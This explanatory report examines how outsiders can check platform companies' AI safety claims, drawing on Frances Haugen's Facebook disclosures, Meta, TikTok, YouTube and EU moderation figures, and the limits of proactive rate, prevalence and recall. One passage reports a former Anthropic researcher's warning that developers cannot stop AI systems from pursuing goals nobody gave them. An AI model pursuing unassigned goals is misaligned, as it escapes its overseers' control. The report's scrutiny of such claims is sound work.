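# Whistleblowers and the credibility of AI safety claims by platform companies

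## What platform companies claim about their AI, and why outsiders struggle to check it

Platform companies run widely used social networks, such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, or public AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT. They rely on AI to find posts that break their rules, choose what each user sees and write chatbot replies. They also make safety claims, which are public statements that these systems prevent, detect or limit some harm. Parents, advertisers, investors and legislators act on these claims, but most of the records that would confirm or refute them are on the companies' own servers.

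Part of what the public knows about those records comes from whistleblowers. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, regulator, legislator or journalist. The best known in this field is Frances Haugen, who copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research at Facebook (now Meta) in 2021.

### Three kinds of system and what companies claim for them

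A classifier is an AI model that scores content by how likely it is to break a rule. A post that scores above a set threshold may come down automatically or go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more rule-breaking posts but also removes more innocent ones, so a company that reports progress has to report both. Meta (2026) did so in March, when it announced that newer AI systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta gave no sample size and did not explain who decided which posts broke the rule. It also compared the AI only with its review teams, so the result doesn't show how much of all the solicitation on the service the AI caught. If the teams found 5 of every 100 such posts, for example, the AI found 10. The result matters because Meta plans to use these systems across its apps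 over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors for moderation.

Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees. In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), TikTok wrote that it was testing ways to avoid showing people runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. The company reasoned that a long series of such videos may be harmful even if a single one is not. TikTok gave no figures in the statement and did not promise a date.

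In October 2025, Instagram, which Meta owns, wrote that teenagers "will see content" similar to that of a PG-13 film, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Begins 'PG-13' Content Restrictions For Teen Accounts*. PG-13 is the US rating that warns parents of material unsuitable for children under 13. Meta has since reworded the announcement twice, the second time after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the body behind the film ratings. The announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), now describes the resemblance as a goal. It includes one measurement, for which Meta asked parents in the United States and Britain to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2% of the posts struck most parents as inappropriate, a figure that would leave out a post that 45% of parents objected to.

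The newest safety claims concern what chatbots, and the general-purpose models behind them, write to people in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported a 65 to 80% reduction in ChatGPT responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior." OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts but set the standard itself. Seven months later, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains in cases where the risk becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% where suicide or self-harm was involved and by 16% where harm to others was. These results come from internal evaluations on conversations that imitate high-risk situations.

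A percentage gain like this is hard to interpret without knowing the model's starting rate. Going from 40 safe responses in a hundred to 60 is a 50% improvement, and so is going from 60 to 90, but the first model still fails in 40 of every hundred such conversations and the second in 10. Success in simulated conversations also does not establish how often the model fails with real users, whose conversations OpenAI holds.

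### What the company holds and what outsiders see

To check claims like these properly, a person would need four things: the content itself, including what the company has removed; logs of what the system showed to whom and what it did with each post; the company's internal experiments, which compare users who had a protection with users who did not; and a count of what the systems missed. The count is the hardest to get. A company can estimate it by having people label a random sample of everything on the service, but an outsider has no way to draw that sample.

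Outsiders instead get summary figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put "enforcement precision" for the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, so it doesn't measure how much rule-breaking content the company missed. If 1,000 posts break a rule and the company removes 100 posts, 91 of them correctly, precision is 91%, but 909 rule-breaking posts are still up. Meta also publishes prevalence, the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, it was 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter. Prevalence does reflect misses, but Meta controls the samples and labels used to calculate it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, so AI will help both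 to remove rule-breaking content and to estimate how much of it people saw.

Haugen made this imbalance central to her case to the US Senate. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she argued that "only Facebook gets to look under the hood", and compared its regulators to a transport department that could regulate cars only by watching them drive down the highway. She added that when cigarette makers claimed filters made smoking safer, scientists could buy the cigarettes and test them, but nobody outside Facebook could test its ranking system in the same way. In December, she asked a House subcommittee for "the ability to audit what they tell us" (*Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, 2021).

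The cigarette comparison is a little too strong, since outsiders can open accounts and record what the service shows them. But they cannot use those accounts to see what it shows everyone else. Even legislators may get little information when they ask a company for it. Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published a letter to TikTok in which Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recalled asking the company in 2021 for its research on teenage mental health. They wrote that TikTok sent screenshots of its website and third-party reports that were already public.

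Companies have some good reasons for withholding records. Logs contain people's private information, and a spammer who knew a classifier's exact threshold could write posts that score just below it. These reasons apply much less to sample sizes, error rates and experimental designs.

### Frances Haugen's disclosure

Haugen had worked at large technology companies since 2006, including Google, Yelp and Pinterest, mostly on products that rank or recommend content. She told the Senate that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her "was radicalized online". She was lead product manager for civic misinformation, meaning false claims about elections and public life, and later worked on counter-espionage. In December 2020 Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team, which she had been part of. The following spring she contacted John Tye, a lawyer and founder of the legal group Whistleblower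 Aid, and she left Facebook in May 2021.

Before leaving Facebook, Frances Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages of research reports, employees' online discussions and draft presentations to senior managers. They included internal estimates of how much harmful content the company's AI missed. She told *60 Minutes* that she copied so much because she wanted to take out enough "that no one can question that this is real", according to the transcript in CBS News' *Whistleblower*.

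Haugen's lawyers disclosed the papers over several months to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. They filed at least eight complaints, which TheWrap's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Ex-Product Manager Who Gave SEC Tens of Thousands* dates to September 2021. The lawyers removed the names of users and junior employees from the copies Congress received. *The Wall Street Journal* worked from the same documents and began publishing in mid-September, before the public knew who had supplied them. Haugen identified herself on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

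The last stage, the "Facebook Papers", began on 25 October, when 17 US news organisations and a separate group of European outlets started publishing at an agreed hour (Los Angeles Times, *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?*, 2021). These newsrooms had the redacted copies that Congress had received. Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints with the SEC in February 2022.

### Three ways a claim can fail

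The SEC complaints accused Facebook of "material misrepresentations and omissions". As Tye explained to CBS News in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, a listed company may not lie to its investors or withhold material information from them.

Meta's March 2026 announcement would be false if the company's tests had found that its AI caught less sexual solicitation than the review teams did. Anyone with the test results could check this in an afternoon, but it is nearly impossible to check without them.

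A true claim can also mislead if the company leaves out something that would change how people understood it. The clearest example is TikTok's 2021 statement that it was testing a safeguard against runs of similar videos. It was, but in August 2026 Bloomberg reported that, according to a confidential company document, TikTok had kept the safeguard from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. The Next Web's article *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* described the purpose as measuring whether people used the app less with the safer feed. The group without the safeguard included minors, among them Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed 7,563 videos he had watched in his last two weeks and classed 73% of them as containing themes such as sadness or personal struggles.

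TikTok responded that it is committed to user safety. Its experiment used a comparison group, which is the ordinary way to find out whether a safeguard works, as Blackburn and Blumenthal concede in their letter. One death in that group cannot show that the missing safeguard caused it. But a parent who read in December 2021 that TikTok was testing protections could not have known that a test could leave their child without them, or that the company was weighing the protection against time spent in the app.

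Other claims were once true but are now out of date, so a safety claim needs a date and, for a chatbot, the name of the model. In 2025, Meta began concentrating its own searches for violations on illegal content and the most severe kinds, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. An older statement about how much rule-breaking content Meta found before users reported it may have been accurate at the time but may no longer hold for milder violations. Claims about chatbots go out of date even faster because developers keep replacing the model. OpenAI repeated its safety tests across several models for this reason, and its May 2026 figures for the default model apply to GPT-5.5 Instant but not necessarily to its successors.

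### Whistleblowers at AI developers

Haugen worked at a social network, but insiders now also come forward from companies that build general-purpose models. In a 2024 complaint, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company illegally restricted workers from speaking about AI's risks, according to an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar. By 2026 AIWI, a group that publishes case studies of whistleblowing in the industry, had collected 22 cases at AI and technology companies, 16 of them anonymous. In one case, according to AIWI, more than half a dozen former employees of X and of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed internal documents about the chatbot Grok.

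These insiders offer different kinds of evidence. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety. Complaining to a supervisor is also whistleblowing, though the public may learn of it only through a court filing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused the two companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that in October he told a New York City Council hearing that leading developers do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing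 goals that nobody gave them. Coxon offered his own judgement as a researcher, whereas Haugen handed over papers that other people had written for their colleagues.

Some departures are harder to classify as whistleblowing. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported his argument that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. A former employee's policy argument counts as whistleblowing only to the extent that it reveals a danger outsiders did not already know about.

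### Kinds of evidence and the questions to put to them

Six kinds of evidence bear on safety claims, and none gives a complete view. Readers can assess each kind by asking who produced it, what they could see, and who can repeat the check.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What they can see | Who can repeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company figures | The company making the claim | Nearly everything, published or not | Usually only the company |
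| Leaked documents | Company staff write them; an insider selects them | Whatever files the insider could open | Others can reread the documents, but seldom rerun the research |
| Testimony | A current or former employee | Their own work and what colleagues told them | Other insiders can confirm or contradict it |
| Court findings | A judge or jury | What the parties put in evidence, including internal documents and sworn answers | A higher court can review the decision; the public can read unsealed exhibits |
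| Research with company cooperation | Outside researchers, sometimes alongside company staff | The data that the company agrees to share | Another team, if the company grants the same access |
| Tests without company cooperation | Researchers, journalists or officials | What the service shows to their accounts | Anyone who can set up similar accounts, until the service changes |

*Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) quotes a tweet in which Facebook replied to Haugen that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company. Facebook also pointed out repeatedly that she had not worked directly on many of the problems she described. Both objections weaken any inference from her files about how common a problem was across the company. They have much less force against a particular finding that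 Facebook's own researchers recorded with their method and numbers. Facebook published some of its Instagram research in September 2021, and it could address its objection about selection more fully by releasing the rest.

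## The companies' own figures: how they are calculated and what they leave out

Most safety figures that platform companies publish are percentages. The same month of moderation can produce a very high or very low percentage, depending on what the company divides by.

### Three percentages from the same thousand posts

Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts on a social network in one month. The company acts on 40 of them, 38 of which its AI found before any user reported them. Together the 1,000 posts draw 500 of the month's 1,000,000 views. The company can calculate three figures from these numbers.

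| Measure | Fraction | In this example | Who can know the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Content the company found before any user reported it ÷ content it acted on | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% | The company, from its own logs |
| Action rate | Rule-breaking content the company acted on ÷ all rule-breaking content | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% | Nobody exactly; the company can estimate it by labelling a random sample of posts |
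| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking content ÷ all views | 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05% | The company, from its own logs, though it has to estimate the numerator |

All three are correct, but a parent who hears only about the 95% is unlikely to guess that 960 of the 1,000 posts are still up.

Facebook's real figures for hate speech in 2021 were similar to these. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) gave a proactive rate of over 97% and a prevalence of about 0.05%, while internal documents that Haugen disclosed put the action rate at 3 to 5%. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, was replying to news reports based on those documents. He denied that Facebook had misrepresented its progress but agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

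The proactive rate is useful because it measures how far a company depends on its users to find harmful posts. When Facebook first published the figure for hate speech, its systems had found only 23.6% of what it removed. But the rate can rise when nothing has improved. If users in the example had not reported the last two posts, the company would have acted on only 38, and its proactive rate would have been 100%. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) describes another case, in which spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. If Meta spots the link before any user reports it, the rate goes up during the attack and down afterwards, with no change in the technology.

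Counting rules also affect the figures. Meta used to treat the comments under a reported post as if users had reported them too. It stopped in 2023, and the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024).

Companies still publish proactive rates without the figures needed to interpret them. In March 2026, Meta announced that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It did not estimate how many scam ads it had missed, so the 92% figure doesn't show whether it caught nearly all scam ads or only a small share.

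Meta does not publish an action rate for hateful conduct. It publishes the amount of content it acted on, prevalence, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. The amount of content acted on cannot replace an action rate, because it rises both when people post more rule-breaking content and when the company catches more of it.

### How the threshold moves the figures

If the company in the example sets a strict threshold for its classifier, it might remove 42 posts, 40 of them hateful and 2 innocent. With a looser threshold, it might remove 1,000 posts, 500 of them hateful and 500 innocent. The action rate would rise from 4% to 50%, but precision would fall from 95% to 50%. Changing the threshold can raise either number, but the company would need a better classifier to raise both.

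According to Rosen, Facebook set a high confidence threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would take down posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. Facebook might instead demote a post that fell below the threshold, showing it to fewer people. The ratio of removals to demotions varies greatly by subject. In the European Union, Facebook removed 923,388 pieces of hateful content in the first half of 2025 and demoted 48,115, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). For violent and graphic content, it removed 26,177 pieces and demoted 284,781.

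Demotion lowers prevalence without removing anything. If the company in the example halves the views of hateful posts from 500 to 250 and shows people other posts instead, prevalence falls to 0.025%, while the action rate stays at 4%. This helps the people who would otherwise have seen the posts, but it does much less for someone whose name and address are in one of them.

### How a company estimates prevalence

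Companies can't have people check every view, so they draw a random sample. Reviewers label whether the content in each sampled view breaks a rule. If 50 views in a sample of 100,000 were of rule-breaking content, the company estimates that such content made up 0.05% of all views.

Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different count. A 95% interval shows this uncertainty and is calculated here as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. If p is 0.05% and n is 100,000, the interval runs from about 0.036% to 0.064%. If the company repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A fall from 0.06% one quarter to 0.05% the next could therefore be due to chance.

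Meta's published ranges are much narrower, often only 0.01 percentage points wide. To get a range of 0.07 to 0.08% from a simple random sample, the company would need to label more than a million views. It can label fewer because it uses stratified sampling for some violations, sampling more heavily where they are more likely. For example, Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes sampling more views from Groups than from the main feed if Groups have more violations. The company then has to weight the results so that Groups do not count for too much. Meta's explanation does not give sample sizes, so outsiders cannot recalculate the ranges.

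For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta often gives only an upper limit on prevalence. If reviewers find no violations in a sample of 10,000 views, the prevalence could still be as high as about 0.03%. A company can lower that limit by reviewing more views, even if its service has not changed.

Meta's sample excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, and covers only the parts of its services that together account for more than 90% of views.

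The 95% interval covers only random sampling error, but labelling mistakes can matter more. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000,000 views are of rule-breaking content, a prevalence of 0.05%, and that reviewers wrongly label one in every 2,000 innocent views as a violation. They will add about 500 false violations, doubling the measured prevalence to 0.1%. Meta sometimes has two people review a sample and a third settle disagreements, which reduces such mistakes.

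In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's prevalence figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. The shift was larger than the width of either range. If the new labels are more accurate, the old figure missed about a third of the views of rule-breaking content.

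A change in measurement may explain part of a more recent improvement in Meta's figures. Meta reported that prevalence for nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with closing gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. Without a comparison of the old and new methods on the same views, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better enforcement.

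The wording of the rule also changes the figure. If a company rewrites its hate speech rule to permit posts that drew 200 of the 500 views in the example, prevalence falls from 0.05% to 0.03%, even though people see the same posts. YouTube's version of prevalence is the "violative view rate", which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the share of video views that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that this rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025.

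### What an average conceals

A global figure can be low even when some users see a lot of harmful content. Suppose 990,000 of the 1,000,000 views in the example are in a widely spoken language, and 300 of them are of hateful posts. The other 10,000 views are in a small language in which the classifier works badly, and 200 of those are of hateful posts. Overall prevalence is still 0.05%, but in the small language it is 2%, 40 times as high.

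The same can happen with individuals. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who views 300 posts a day would see a violation about once a week. The average would be the same if one user in a hundred saw 15 violations a day and everyone else saw none. A classifier's failures are likely to cluster this way because recommender systems show people more of what they have already watched.

Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) lists prevalence by region among outside advisers' suggestions for further detail. The company replied that it planned to adopt some of the suggestions and considered a few others unfeasible. Meta's explanation of prevalence still describes a single global estimate.

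In the European Union, Meta publishes one measure by language, the automation overturn rate, which is the share of automated actions that the company later reversed. In the first half of 2025, it was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it varied widely, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The combined figure was lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages, probably because it also includes automated action against fake accounts. The fake accounts Facebook closes far outnumber the posts it removes. Meta warns that the measure is only a rough guide to mistakes. Many people whose posts the company wrongly removes never appeal.

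### What Meta has published since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations and to limit its own searches to illegal and high-severity content, because it had concluded that it was removing too much. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

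The first results were what one would expect from a higher threshold. Meta acted on less content in many policy areas, and users reported a larger share of that content before Meta found it. Meta's mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), they had fallen by more than 75%.

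A company can halve its mistakes without making its systems more accurate, by removing half as much. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better test, and Meta first published a global figure for it in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. That is close to the better end of Meta's estimate for December 2024. The comparison is rough, since the 75% fall in mistakes covers only the United States, but it suggests that much of the fall came from removing less.

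Meta also reported these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This is correct too, but the denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which the company had no reason to act on. If people posted 200 billion items in the quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

Meta has said that the prevalence of harmful content, or how often people saw it, stayed largely the same in most areas afterward. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

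| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Last quarter before the new policy |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
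| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in six quarters. Someone who read each report separately would have seen small exceptions, each with its own explanation. Changes in labelling probably account for part of the rise, but Meta did not cite them for the increases in the first two quarters of 2025. It attributed the second-quarter increase to its effort to reduce mistakes and said it had since taken steps to limit the effect. By Meta's account, then, the new policy exposed people to more violent content, though nobody outside the company can work out how much more.

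Social Media Today argued that Meta was letting through harmful content that its systems could detect and presenting this as good news. That is a fair description of the downside, but other people benefited because their innocent posts stayed up. Meta had good reason to care about them if up to a fifth of its removals were wrong.

Stable prevalence elsewhere is harder to interpret. The automated removals Meta gave up may have made little difference to what people saw. But Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The digital rights group SMEX argued that such changes affect what Meta counts as a violation, so the figures for early 2025 probably do not reflect what was happening on its services. Meta could settle the question for hate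 speech by labelling one sample of content views under both the old and new rules.

### What the EU reports add

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report on their moderation twice a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template that companies have had to use since the second half of 2025. Companies must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, including a breakdown by language. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that a system catches, so it is the closest figure to an action rate that companies have to publish.

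*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first set of these figures from eight platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
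| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor measure of how well a system finds violations when they are rare. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a system that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate. Facebook can therefore report accuracy that rounds to 100% while its systems miss nearly half of the violations.

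The recall figures would be the most valuable in the table if companies had calculated them the same way, but they almost certainly did not. The Commission's instructions for these fields did not specify which content companies should test their systems on. YouTube's figure would mean that automation catches three of every 2,000 violations. That is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement, reported by the NZ Herald, that computers detect 94% of problematic videos before anyone views them. YouTube may have counted only a narrow class of automated decisions.

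TikTok's recall figure probably leaves out the violations TikTok missed. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the same six months, and that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review. TikTok gave the same percentage as its recall, so it probably divided by the violations it had found. If so, the figure is not recall in the usual sense. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives the automated share of removals as 94.1% for the first half of 2026. A high share of automation shows how little TikTok relies on human reviewers, but doesn't measure how much harmful content remains.

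Facebook's recall of 52% is lower than these figures, but its test may have been more accurate. Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore be a mistake.

The EU reports allow one kind of outside check. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and the totals should roughly match. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for decisions that companies took on their own initiative under their own rules. Facebook reported 172 million such decisions and had 184 million in the database. YouTube, excluding ads, reported 30 million but had only 170,000 in the database, and X reported 21 million but had none. Facebook and Instagram also reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked no database records as fully automated. Companies may sort decisions differently, so these mismatches do not establish that anyone lied, but outsiders cannot yet use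 one set of figures to confirm the other.

### Testing the case for prevalence

Companies have a serious argument for preferring prevalence to these measures. Facebook (2019) reasoned that content does harm by being seen, and that views are very unevenly spread. An action rate counts a post that reaches millions of people the same as one that reaches nobody, so a company could raise its rate by removing thousands of posts that nobody would have seen. Prevalence also includes what the company missed. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) therefore called it the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

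Prevalence is clearly better than the proactive rate for that purpose, but it treats every view as equally harmful, as Meta acknowledges. If one category combines self-harm and nudity, a depressed teenager's view of a post encouraging self-harm counts the same as an adult's view of a nude photograph. Separating the categories still does not distinguish between viewers. A threat seen only by its target adds a single view.

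Prevalence also covers only content that breaks a rule. The runs of videos about sadness or extreme dieting that TikTok described in 2021 could fill a teenager's feed without adding to prevalence, because each video might be allowed. Prevalence does not cover every rule either. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset of Meta's figures up to 2025, covers about 16 policy areas but has prevalence for only five of them on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) cites an outside assessment by the accounting firm EY, which found that the company had calculated its figures fairly, but that does not make up for what the figures leave out.

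Prevalence can even fall while people see just as much harmful content. If users in the example start watching twice as many videos, and the extra ones are harmless, the 500 hateful views become 500 out of 2,000,000, and prevalence halves. A company could address this by publishing the number of rule-breaking views alongside the percentage. YouTube declined to do so when it introduced its violative view rate, according to the NZ Herald, because it thought a percentage put the problem in context. On a service with 10 billion views a day, a prevalence of 0.05% means 5 million daily views of rule-breaking content.

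## Leaked internal documents: what the Haugen files and later leaks showed

A proactive rate is not misleading if the speaker makes clear that it is a share of what the company removed. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was not always clear about this. On 28 October 2020 he told the US Senate that the company had gone from finding and taking down "about 20% of the hate speech on the service" to "about 94% of the hate speech that we ended up taking down". He described the first figure as a share of all hate speech and the second as a share of removals, so a senator could easily have concluded that Facebook used to catch a fifth of all hate speech and now caught nearly all of it. Both numbers were almost certainly proactive rates, since the earlier one is close to the 23.6% that Facebook first published.

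In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that an AI, not a person, was responsible for "more than 95% of the hate speech that we take down", according to a Bloomberg story in Daily Maverick. This overstated the AI's role, because that figure, known as the proactive rate, also counts posts that AI flags and a human reviewer then removes.

Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* gives an earlier example. On 10 April 2018, Zuckerberg told senators that AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down". The next day he told a House committee that AI could take down 99% of such content "in our system", a much bigger claim. Several news outlets made the same slip in 2020 by reporting that Facebook's AI caught about 95% of all hate speech on the service.

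### Who estimated the action rate, and how

Facebook's own staff thought the company acted on only a few percent of hate speech. CBS News' *Facebook is misleading the public on progress against hate speech, violence, misinformation* quotes the best-known estimate, from March 2021, that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement, "despite being the best in the world at it". The Financial Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, attributed the estimate to a group of Facebook researchers. CNN (2021) traced it to a document on "problematic non-violating narratives", or harmful messages that break no rule, so the researchers seem to have mentioned the estimate only in passing.

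In mid-2019, a senior engineer and research scientist had given an even lower estimate of 2%, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal report. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20% without a major change in strategy. He was passing on the "best estimates I have seen", not his own measurement.

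| Internal document | Where it applies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Demoting on Integrity Signals* (2019) | Facebook as a whole | About 2% of hate speech |
| Document on non-violating narratives (March 2021) | Facebook as a whole | 3 to 5% of hate speech; about 0.6% of violence and incitement |
| Passage to which Kissane traces the 3 to 5% | Facebook as a whole | Under 5% of hate speech, and closer to 3% in more rigorous versions; about 0.6% of violence and incitement |
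| *A first look at the minimum integrity holdout* | Many combinations of language and country | "probably ~3%" for hate speech and borderline hate |
| *Afghanistan Hate Speech analysis* | Afghanistan | 0.23% of hate speech |

Some of these five apparent confirmations probably rest on the same work, since two include the same 0.6% for violence and incitement. The 3% in the holdout document may be the amount by which Facebook's systems reduced hate speech, rather than the share of posts they acted on. In a holdout experiment, a company withholds a protection from some users and compares them with everyone else.

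Kissane reasons that companies can make such estimates from the samples people label to train classifiers. The passages she quotes include no sample size or margin of error. But one author called the figure of under 5% "actually an optimistic estimate" and compared it with earlier, more rigorous rounds, so staff had made such estimates more than once.

It is also unclear whether the percentages measure posts or views. The engineer wrote of "hate speech on the platform", which seems to mean posts. The Journal, which reviewed the documents, reported that the posts Facebook's AI removed accounted for 2% of the views of hate speech, and it described the 3 to 5% in the same way. The two measures can differ widely. If ten hateful posts draw 1,000 views in total and one of them draws 900, a company that removes only that one has an action rate of 10% by posts and 90% by views.

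Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone objected that the statistic covered only automatic removals, not posts that the company demoted or took down after human review. The Journal's reference to "automated systems" supports him. But the author Kissane quotes wrote "we miss 95% of violating hate speech", which implies that human reviewers caught little of the rest.

Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2020. If the estimates that it acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech do refer to posts, users published roughly 440 to 740 million pieces that quarter.

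### Facebook's reply, and how far it holds

Guy Rosen replied that people should judge Facebook by prevalence. In 2020, 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views were of hateful content, according to Fortune (2020). By his reply in October 2021, the figure was about 5. Rosen argued that removal is only one way to keep people from seeing hate speech. Facebook also demoted posts and stopped recommending groups and pages that regularly published material likely to break the rules.

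Automatic removals cannot explain much of that fall. If the posts that Facebook's AI removed accounted for at most 5% of the views of hate speech, even going from no automatic removals to that level would have lowered prevalence by only about 5%. The rest of the drop must have come from demotion, human review, changes to recommendations or users posting less hate, which is plausible after the US election of November 2020. This supports Rosen's argument that a count of removals misses most of what Facebook does to reduce hate speech. It also means the 97% proactive rate had very little to do with the improvement.

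If Facebook's researchers weighted these estimates by views, as the Journal reported, the company's usual objection that action rates ignore how many people saw each post doesn't apply. Demotion is a better defence, but Facebook declined to tell Bloomberg what percentage of hate speech it demoted. That figure would have helped to show whether the company had demoted most of the remaining 95% or left it alone. Rosen did not mention that, according to the Journal, accounts went unpunished when Facebook demoted their posts instead of deleting them.

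Haugen objected to relying on an average, and told British legislators on 25 October 2021 that hate speech was far more common among some groups of users. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm, Facebook's own research linked hate speech to people with better digital skills, who used those skills to seek out more of it.

Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on their public commitments, compared the two sets of figures in *Cross-checking Facebook* (Rochefort and Rogoff, 2021) and called them "not technically contradictory" but typical of a long-standing strategy to obfuscate. That description fits Zuckerberg's testimony, in which he gave Congress the more flattering number and worded it badly. It is too harsh for Facebook's quarterly reports, which by late 2020 also included prevalence. But Facebook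 did not publish its estimates of the action rate, although staff had been discussing them since at least 2019.

### Why the AI missed so much

The engineer who gave the 2% figure doubted that Facebook would ever have a model "that captures even a majority of integrity harms" ("integrity" is the company's word for work against abuse). Facebook's AI could not consistently recognise videos of shootings filmed from the gunman's point of view. It labelled some livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a carwash, according to the AI Incident Database. It also confused cockfights with car crashes, which puzzled Facebook's researchers for weeks. These examples don't show how often the AI made such mistakes.

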